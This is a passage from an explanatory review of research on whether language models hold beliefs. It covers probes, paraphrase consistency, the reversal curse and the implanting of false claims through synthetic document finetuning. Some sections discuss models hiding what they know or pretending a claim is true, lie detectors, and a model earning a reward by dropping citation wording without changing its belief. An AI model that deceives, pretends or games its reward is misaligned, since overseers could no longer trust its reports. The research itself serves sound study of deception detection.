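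Passing this test means little unless the answers are also informative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that, for every question with three possible answers, assigns a probability of 1/3 to each answer and 2/3 to its denial. These probabilities are perfectly coherent but give no information about which answer is correct.

### Paraphrase and implication

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether rewording changes a model's answer. They wrote 328 patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" should have the same completion. They limited each model to suitable answers, such as the names of television networks, and counted how often two patterns for the same fact produced the same answer. The best model, BERT-large,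 was consistent for 61% of pairs. It answered 48% of the standard questions correctly, but gave the correct answer under every wording for only 30% of the facts.

Consistency was higher for facts the model seemed to have learned. When at least one wording produced the correct answer, BERT-large was consistent 65% of the time, compared with 48% when none did, so some of the inconsistency may have come from guessing. High consistency is not enough by itself, since a model that always gave the most common answer would be perfectly consistent but correct only 23% of the time.

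*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* found a similar pattern in models with about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned to answer questions or classify claims. On one set of questions, the model gave the same answer to a question and its paraphrase 69.5% of the time. The figure was 92% when the model answered the original correctly and 61% when it didn't. On a harder set, overall consistency was only 26%.

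The researchers also tested whether the models' answers respected implication. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When a model accepted the first kind of claim, it classified the second correctly 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models made this kind of inference only 16.5% of the time.

A model could get both the high forward score and the low reverse score without connecting the claims at all. Suppose it accepts 84% of the first claims and classifies 86% of the second correctly, and its mistakes on the two are unrelated. It would score 86% on the forward test. When it got the second claim wrong, it would still accept the first 84% of the time, so it would score 16% on the reverse test. The high forward score is therefore weak evidence that the models drew the inference.

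Later results suggest that larger training sets make answers more stable. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared RoBERTa models trained on one million to about 30 billion tokens. Accuracy and consistency under paraphrase both rose with each increase in training data.

### Probability coherence in current models

Potash's main test concerned implications between probabilities. If z stands for the possible explanations of some evidence, the *law of total probability* says that

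P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z),

where P(X | z) is the probability of X if explanation z is correct. One prompt contained reports about whether a textile plant would close, including one from a newspaper that might be careful or careless. Given the evidence, the probability that the newspaper was careful was 0.258. The plant had a 0.114 chance of closing if it was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, so the overall probability was

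0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The comparison used *log-odds*, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. If the other answers implied 0.307 and the direct answer was 0.40, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

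The average gap was smallest for the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37), a smaller and faster model. For the two most coherent models, it amounted to less than two percentage points. The gaps nearly disappeared in simple problems where the prompt gave every number, since the model only had to calculate. They were largest when the prompt described the evidence in words and the claim combined several parts, averaging 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

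Potash asked some questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". The gap typically varied between wordings by 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Haiku, or about 4 and 15 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of this is probably random variation between replies, because Potash asked each wording only once. In four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol at a low level, part of the incoherence remained after allowing for such variation, so asking again and averaging would not remove it.

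In every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The gap can therefore help indicate error when the correct answer is unknown, although some correlation is inevitable because two estimates of one probability can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. Longer reasoning did not make a model more coherent on the same question.

These problems all described invented situations and gave the evidence in the prompt. The results show that the best current models can combine evidence fairly consistently, but they don't show whether the models are equally consistent about facts learned in training.

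### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also answer a question correctly but fail when the question is reversed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts in each order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. For facts trained with the description first, the largest model was 96.7% accurate when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% accurate when given the name and asked for the description. Adding other facts stated in both orders to the training data did not help.

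For facts learned with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one. The model gave the true reversed sentence no advantage over false ones, so the failure was more than a difficulty with recall. However, GPT-4 could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt. The failure therefore came from what the model learned by training on the sentence, not from a general inability to infer one sentence from the other.

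"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities tested, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because text about Tom Cruise is much more common than text about his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and many people who read her name in an article about him would not recognise it later.

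Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. They reduced it by also training models on reversed text, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The training task also affects the problem. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its score by about 70 points.

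A model's failure to answer one question therefore doesn't show that it lacks the fact. Researchers should ask in both directions before drawing that conclusion.

### Stated answers and next-word probabilities

A model's direct answer can also disagree with how it completes text. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared the two in open models released by May 2024. To get the *stated answer*, they asked a multiple-choice question, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2. To get what they call the *revealed belief*, they described the die, wrote "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability the model gave to each number as the next word.

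Large models almost always chose the right answer, 1/6, in the multiple-choice version, but their next-word probabilities were much less even and usually favoured 1. The researchers measured error as the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome and the correct probability. For the base version of Llama-3-70B, this error averaged 0.11 for a single die and rose to 0.25 when the text first mentioned an earlier roll that had no effect on the next one. Models also favoured option A when a person in the text chose at random between lettered options, and favoured "Left" over "Right".

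A model can show this difference without having two conflicting beliefs about dice, because its next-word probabilities are predictions about text, and people writing about dice may mention some numbers more than others. A model could represent the chance of each face as 1/6 and still predict that a writer will say "1". "Revealed belief" is therefore a misleading name for these probabilities unless the text makes them match the chances the model assigns to the outcomes. Probes can also pick up likely wording instead of truth.

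Sometimes, though, next-word probabilities were better than the stated answer. When the text said that a roll was even and greater than 2, these probabilities mostly excluded the impossible numbers. Llama-3-70B's probabilities were within 0.10 of the correct values on average, while its multiple-choice answer was wrong every time. The model used the information in one task but not in the other, so neither type of answer fully showed what it could work out.

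### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

To deal with such disagreements, Smolin and Wilder propose testing whether one hidden number can explain many different answers, rather than treating any single answer as the belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They used 16 prompts for each case, each in a separate conversation.

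| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the probability of disease |
| Five-option judgement | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
| Probability threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Cost of errors | 4 | A missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening |
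| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three types come in sets matched by the probability above which one should act. By the earlier formula for bets, this threshold is 20% for the three examples, and 5%, 10% and 33.3% for the other sets.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one degree of belief, z, for each case. When asked for a probability, it gives a number that varies randomly around z. When asked for a decision, its chance of acting depends on z as follows:

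logit P(act on prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every case. Together they set the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger βⱼ makes the chance of acting change more sharply around the threshold. The table shows the chance of acting for two made-up prompts that both have a threshold of 0.2.

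| Hidden belief z | β = 1, α = 1.39 | β = 5, α = 6.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 94% |

Because βⱼ is always positive, a higher belief cannot make action less likely. Without such a restriction, the method could explain almost any behaviour. Wilder argues in a separate essay that predictable behaviour is evidence of belief only if it is predictable in the way a reasonably rational believer's would be, since plenty of predictable systems have no beliefs.

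The researchers fitted the prompt numbers on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranked in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

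Allowing each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions. In capable models, decisions also contained little information about the true outcome beyond what z captured. If a model had based its screening decisions partly on patient facts that didn't affect its z, then among patients with the same z, those decisions should still have been related to the disease.

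The method also worked on kinds of question it had not been fitted to. For this test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the prompts with an instructed threshold τ:

logit P(act) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

They fitted these numbers on two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then predicted a new framing in a new domain. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They could therefore predict a model's response to a bet about a werewolf from how it had applied thresholds and weighed costs in the other two domains.

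In the best models, a single stated probability predicted choices nearly as well as all the other answers combined, keeping over 90% of their predictive performance above guessing. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for instance, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. This weakens the objection that reports need not come from introspection, because the reports predicted the models' choices regardless of how they were produced. In weaker models, a stated probability was a poorer summary of z, and z itself was less closely related to their choices.

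Weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when the prompt gave a threshold. Their choices still tended to rise with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't translate them reliably into probabilities. The framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. However, the method may hide a general preference for the first option, because the option to act always came first in the kidney and Werewolf prompts and αⱼ would absorb any such preference.

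All three domains in the experiment involve uncertain judgements from evidence in the prompt. None of the 16 prompts negated or paraphrased a plain fact, so a model could do very well in the experiment and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

A good fit also does not show that z exists inside the model. The prompts told models to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate of the probability in each conversation and compare it with the threshold. If the estimates were similar in all 16 conversations, the fit would be good even if no activation recorded the probability before the reasoning began. Researchers could check whether activations did record it by training a probe to predict z from activations at the end of the case description, and testing whether changing those activations altered the decisions as expected.

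Smolin and Wilder tested how much the estimate depends on the reasoning. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers given after one line of reasoning usually helped predict those given after another, but less well than they predicted answers that followed the same reasoning. The measured belief therefore depends partly on the particular conversation, as well as on the model.

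## Probes and answers compared on the same facts

Smolin and Wilder tested a model's answers against one another. A probe offers an outside check. Researchers can probe a model and question it about the same facts, then see where the results disagree. But a disagreement shows only that at least one method is wrong about the belief, not which one. Researchers have therefore tried to implant false claims in models so that they know in advance what a model ought to believe.

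### When a probe and an answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with elicited answers on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (school science) and CREAK (claims about well-known people and things). Casper (2023), a co-author, said in a talk of the same name that probes usually do slightly better, so a model's answers might be 70% accurate and a probe on the same model 75% accurate. Some researchers had interpreted such gaps as cases where the model knew the truth but said something false.

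The gap alone doesn't support that reading. If the probe is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the answers are right on 70, both might be right on the same 70, with the probe alone right on another 5. Or both might be right on 60, with the probe alone right on 15 and the answers alone right on 10. The methods disagree on 5 questions in the first case and 25 in the second, and the answers are right on 10 of those 25.

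*Cognitive Dissonance* therefore compared the probability that each method gave to the correct answer on each question. It called a disagreement *confabulation* when one method was confident and the other unsure, *heterogeneity* when the two methods did better on different questions, and *deception* when the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. Confabulation and heterogeneity explained much more of the disagreement than deception did. The results were also roughly symmetrical between the two methods, with no notable cluster of questions on which the model seemed to be hiding what it knew.

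Much of the probe's advantage came from cases where the probe and the model gave similar probabilities on opposite sides of the cutoff. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.55, the model is marked wrong and the probe right. The probe had learned where to put the cutoff from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Training the model on the same examples made its answers more accurate than the probe's. This makes the accuracy comparison fairer but also changes the model, so the new answers don't necessarily reveal what the original model believed.

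*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found an extreme version of the same problem in small models judging whether a conclusion was valid. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters said "yes" to nearly everything, but the difference between its log probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid cases with an AUROC of 0.91. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" therefore corrected most of the errors without any access to the activations. After such a correction, the probes' AUROC was still higher by 0.008 to 0.076. A similar model with 4 billion parameters needed no correction and was 91.4% accurate.

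*The Confidence Manifold* compared P(True) in Qwen2-7B with an internal measure based on how close an activation lies to the average activation for correct answers. On SciQ and two other standard datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as the internal measure. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions, P(True)'s AUROC fell to 0.48, while the internal measure reached 0.93.

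Truth labels count an answer as wrong even when it faithfully reports a mistaken belief, so this result doesn't clearly favour the probe as a measure of belief. Suppose a model says that people use only 10% of their brains, and a probe classifies the claim as false. The model may represent the claim as false and repeat it because people often write it. Or it may believe the claim, and the probe may have learned from its labels to recognise what popular misconceptions have in common. *The Confidence Manifold* favours the second kind of explanation, in which the model's output reflects a mistaken belief.

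Agreement between the methods is only slightly more informative, since a probe applied just before the reply may be detecting the reply itself.

### False claims implanted on purpose

Implanting false beliefs in a model could help researchers tell a measure of belief from a truth detector. If a researcher has made a model believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, a good measure of belief should detect that belief, and a truth detector should not. Slocum and colleagues tried this with 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

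| Grade | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, to settle questions the claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be as long if gravity followed an inverse-cube law. They then used three methods to implant the claim, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

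*Prompting* placed the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's first message. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive versions for each claim, and the researchers kept the best. *Mechanistic editing* changed selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350 °F with 450 °F. *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

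The researchers tested whether the models used a claim by setting tasks and asking for estimates, like the oven code and bakery budget for the cake claim. They tested resistance by telling the model it had just been finetuned on something false, asking it to criticise a text that made the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

They also applied two kinds of probe. The *standard probe* was a logistic regression trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. An implanted false claim passed only if the probe rated it true and rated the real fact false.

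The researchers trained the *adversarial probe* to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because half the implanted claims were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim had been implanted.

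| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the claim in tasks and estimates | Usually | Not reliably | Usually |
| Model keeps the claim when challenged | Often not | Often not | Usually |
| Standard probe rates the claim true | Usually | Not reliably | Usually |
| Adversarial probe misses the falsehood | Seldom | Seldom | For every later event and 3 of 5 earlier ones |

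Egregious claims did worse than the rest. Claims about events after the training data ended did well, but they are weak evidence, because the unmodified model often favoured the false version too. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so a story in which nothing happened sounded more likely. They also left out replies that an automated judge rated ambiguous, so the rates give little information about models that hedged.

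### Models that act like believers

The prompted models matter most for measurement because they used the false claims in their work and the standard probe rated those claims true, yet they often dropped the claims when challenged. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. When told that it had been finetuned on something false, the prompted model gave the real result, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

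Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't change what a model believes. If so, a probe and a model's behaviour can agree and both be wrong about what the model believes. The probe may have been tracking what the prompt presented as true, much as role instructions raised the probe scores of claims that a historical character would have accepted.

However, a model that gives up a claim under challenge may still have believed it. The prompted model's only evidence for the Kansas result was the prompt, and its training pointed the other way. Someone who had read a single report might reasonably abandon it once warned about false information. Models can also abandon what they learned in ordinary training. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed account of the false claim. For most kinds of claim, the unmodified model then sided with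 the falsehood about as often as SDF models sided with the truth after reading a detailed account of the truth. A test of resistance therefore needs a comparison with facts the model learned in the ordinary way, under equally strong pressure.

The researchers also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions, so those can't distinguish belief from pretence. Its score fell when the researchers asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, and also in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. In those situations, the pretending model used the claim much less than the SDF model did for subtle claims and earlier events. Such situations are a useful addition to the basic tests because they give the model a reason to stop pretending without telling it that the claim is in doubt.

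A different way of reading activations did separate prompted claims from trained ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they would make more likely in the output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in these translations. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false claim in the prompt raised the count well above its usual level. In an SDF model, the count was low for the false claim it had been trained on but high for other false claims.

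Sutradhar and Roger then tried to build a model that would believe anything placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in tags before each document, and tested it on new claims. They counted a reply as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims. The lens showed no sign that the model treated the new claims as false. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up these claims more readily than models trained on a single claim did, so the internal reading and the behaviour again supported different conclusions about belief.

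Sutradhar and Roger's definition of belief is also rather strict, since a person can believe something and still say where they read it. Their measure became harder to interpret when they rewarded the model for relying on a claim without citing the prompt. The reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so a model could earn it by no longer writing "the provided facts say", without changing what it believed. They warn that training against a belief metric makes the metric less trustworthy.

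### Gravity in problems and in criticism

The claim about gravity shows that even a trained-in belief can depend on the question. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force to a quarter under the real inverse-square law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues found that the SDF model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

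Two elicited answers conflict here, so the difficulty is visible without reading the activations. The model may have learned the false inverse-cube law for solving problems while keeping the true law for judging statements. It may also have treated the request for criticism as a hint, because asking what is false in a text implies that something is, and the inverse-cube law is the obvious candidate for a model trained on many ordinary physics books. Making the same request about texts with the correct law would help to separate these explanations. If the model called the correct law false about as often, the request would be producing the criticism.

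Other results suggest that the wording affects models' answers but doesn't fully explain them. Attributing the text to another model sometimes made the SDF models better at finding the falsehood. When models saw full accounts of the true and false worlds side by side, neither prompting nor SDF made them reliably choose the false one for egregious claims. The SDF models therefore still had access to the real facts in those cases, so it would be inaccurate to say simply that they believed or didn't believe the claims.

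### Is a trained-in claim a fair stand-in?

Implanted claims are useful only if they resemble ordinary beliefs. There is good reason to expect some resemblance, since models acquire most of their knowledge by training on documents. Models trained only on English SDF documents also repeated the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Longer reasoning made little difference to how a version of Qwen3-32B treated the claims, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions with other facts it knew.

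The training also leaves traces that ordinary learning might not. Without precautions, SDF models brought up their implanted claims in unrelated conversations. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, probably because the invented documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues found that an adversarial probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed and partly to features of hypothetical scenarios. The probe could therefore detect an implanted claim by the style of its training documents. Slocum and colleagues note that a model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out.

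Training on a claim can also teach a model to pretend that it is true. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The warning made training less effective for the egregious claims but had little effect on the others. They then trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. Whether training produces belief or pretence thus seems to depend more on whether the model is trained to pretend than on whether the text is marked as false.

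A model may also answer direct questions about a claim correctly without the claim affecting anything else it does. Early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used SDF to teach models that certain behaviour earned rewards. The models reliably stated this when asked, but it often did not show up in later tasks.

Using SDF to evaluate measures of belief can also be circular. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether SDF has worked with much the same methods they would use to check any other belief. If they accept a claim as implanted because the model repeats it, they can't then use that claim as independent evidence that repetition measures belief. They can do better by establishing the belief with one kind of test, such as choices with harmful consequences, and then using that belief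 to evaluate a different kind of test.

The plausible claims make the best test cases, but they are also the easiest. SDF worked better the more probability the unmodified model gave to the false answer, and this relation accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A subtle claim about Roman concrete conflicts little with what the model already knows. Gravity is a harder and more informative test of whether a probe reports belief or truth, but the researchers can't be sure whether the model believes the true claim about gravity or the false one.

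Prompted cases are a poor substitute for trained ones in lie detection too. In 2026, researchers found that detectors based on activations or answer probabilities did worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

### What an agent represents, reports and does

A model may also represent a fact and report it correctly but fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such failures in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a nine-by-nine grid maze with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions.

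They trained probes to read the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They estimated how much the model valued each situation from the moves it made. From these they calculated the *belief–action gap* for a chosen move a:

R = max over moves a′ of E[value of a′] − E[value of a],

where E averages over the positions that the probes consider possible. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in one square, where moving right is worth 1 and moving up 0, and a 20% chance that it is in another, where the values are reversed. Moving right is worth 0.8 on average and moving up 0.2. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

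The researchers measured this gap for moves that they forced the model to make before any reasoning, and again after it had reasoned.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe within one square of the position | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Moves predicted by the estimated values | 29.2% | 45.2% |
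| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that reasoning made the model's moves fit its beliefs better but made those beliefs vaguer. A simpler explanation for the vagueness is that the probes read only the last three tokens before the move. The grid was still in the prompt, so the model could look up its position there instead of carrying it to the end of its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues warn that decoding a fact from activations does not give direct access to a belief.

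The fall in the gap is also uncertain because, before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only slightly more than 25% of moves, the rate expected from guessing among four possible moves. Some of the large initial gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model valued rather than from its failure to act on what it believed.

In three simpler cases, the model moved in a direction that it correctly reported, in a separate run, was blocked by a wall. It could evidently work out that the wall was there but didn't use this when choosing its move.

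They also tracked the move the model favoured at intermediate points in its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes of favoured move coincided with any of six reports about the current situation becoming correct or incorrect. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six reports stayed correct. Reaching the goal takes planning, and a model can know where it, the key and the door are and still plan a bad route, so these switches needn't mean that it was ignoring its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's single-step decisions required much less planning, which may partly explain why stated probabilities predicted choices so well there.

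Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the moves directly. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Changing the activations had far less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. These edits targeted the choice of move, not the position or the key, so they don't show whether the model was using the facts that the probes had decoded.

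## What a failed test shows about belief

A failed test can count against a method, against a model's representations, or against the idea that the model has beliefs at all. The argument that a failure shows there is no belief goes like this:

1. A good measure of belief passes the basic tests.
2. This method fails one of them on some statement.
3. So the method does not measure the model's belief about that statement.
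4. So the model has no belief about it.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A probe's failure doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, just as a broken thermometer doesn't show that a room has no temperature. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose results on negation started the debate, don't draw this conclusion. When they criticise the probes, they assume for the sake of argument that models have beliefs, and they treat whether models actually do as a separate and largely empirical question.

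Step 4 also requires the premise that the method would have found a belief if the model had one. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 50% chance of having a belief about some statement, and that a method always fails when there is no belief. If the method would pass only 20% of the time when there is a belief, a failure lowers the probability of belief from 50% to 44%. If it would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 5%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were probably closer to the less sensitive method, since they read three late layers of one model and were trained mostly on affirmative sentences.

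Step 1 is also too strong because people fail basic tests. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman, Linda, as outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. A conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, yet we don't conclude that these people had no beliefs about Linda. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require only that a model's representation, like people's beliefs, be coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful.

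An accurate measure of people's beliefs about Linda would fail the conjunction test, so a failure can reflect incoherent beliefs rather than a faulty measure. Researchers can check whether the incoherence comes from the model or the method by looking for it in a different kind of evidence. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it used that law to solve problems but rejected it when criticising a text. This conflict appeared in the model's own writing, so no probe could have created it.

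A believer can be only so incoherent. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that states that don't fit together with others are not beliefs. People make mistakes about Linda in particular circumstances, but they would have no trouble with "Linda is not a bank teller". If someone misjudged most sentences containing "not", we would first suspect that they had misunderstood the word.

### Five explanations of a failure

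At least five things could explain why a probe fails a basic test. Each predicts a different result in a suitable experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a proxy | Test it on statements where the proxy and truth differ | Its verdicts follow the proxy |
| A general representation exists, but training missed it | Train on many kinds of statement and test on a kind left out | The new probe succeeds |
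| The representation is narrow | Train a new probe on the kind of statement that caused the failure | It also fails, or succeeds only on that kind |
| The model does not know the fact | Put the relevant information in the prompt | The failure disappears |
| Nothing belief-like exists | Search every layer, change each candidate and observe the model's answers | No candidate guides the answers as a belief would |

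The evidence mostly suggests that probes fail on negation because of how they were trained. When Haller and colleagues retrained probes on negated sentences, they did about as well as the probes for the original sentences.

A researcher's choice of labels can also hide a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes recovered the state of all 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers get very different results if they label the squares relative to the player whose turn it is instead of as black or white. They suggest that "true" might be a similarly doubtful label. The labels "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts" would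 match "true" on most sentences in a dataset, but might give different results elsewhere.

The failure of probes on new kinds of dishonesty is harder to explain. Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training may have missed it. A probe trained only on sentences that followed a request to be dishonest had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth, as one might expect from its reversed labels. Their probe trained on all the datasets did well everywhere, but it may have combined several narrow signals.

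Ying and colleagues also looked for representations of truth shared by some domains but not all. They erased the information that linear probes could use to detect one type of truth, such as definitional truth, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes remained perfect on their own type, but they transferred well to only some of the others and failed completely on the rest. They used these results to estimate how widely the types share directions, and most of the weight went to directions common to three to six domains. A model can therefore have a partly general representation of truth even if many probes trained on it fail to transfer.

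The model's ignorance is easiest to rule out when the prompt contains the relevant facts. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right degree of belief is 0.4, whatever the model learned in training. The test would also show whether a probe's scores track confidence, which is hard to tell from statements that are simply true or false.

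For facts learned in training, researchers can check whether ignorance explains a failed test by using only questions that the model answers correctly in another format. Haller and colleagues ran a check of this kind, and it suggests that ignorance does not explain why typos lowered their scores. Poulis and colleagues did not run this check on their longer sums and counting tasks, so ignorance could still explain failures on those.

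The hardest explanation to establish is that the model has no belief at all, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Levinstein and Herrmann propose telling a model to think hard about a sentence before probing it. Poulis and colleagues later similarly asked whether each statement was correct, which changed the truth direction and helped some probes transfer. Perhaps a model assesses a statement only when the prompt makes that useful. If so, a probe could fail on bare statements because the model had not yet judged them, even though it could have.

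Two kinds of evidence suggest that language models have something like beliefs. Changing a model's activations along a truth direction can change its verdicts, and Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number per case predicted many of a capable model's choices. Neither result shows that the model has a belief about any particular statement on which a probe fails.

### Why passing is not enough

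A measure can pass the basic tests without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who reverses an uncle's bad stock tips. If the tips are wrong 90% of the time, the forecasts are right 90% of the time. But the uncle buys the stocks he expects to rise, so anyone who took the forecasts for his beliefs would wrongly predict what he buys.

The forecasts can also satisfy the logical tests. If the uncle gives a stock a probability p of rising, the forecaster gives it 1 − p, so the probabilities of rising and not rising still add up to 1. A forecaster who reversed every probability this way would fail a test on conjunctions. Suppose the uncle thinks two stocks are independent and gives each a 0.2 chance of rising, so that both rise with probability 0.04. Reversing all three numbers gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.96, which makes the conjunction more probable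 than either part. But a forecaster who reversed only the two individual probabilities and multiplied the results would get 0.64 for the conjunction and pass the test.

A trained probe is in much the same position as the forecaster. Training rewards the probe for matching the labels, whether or not the model itself uses the information in that way. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore turn to three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

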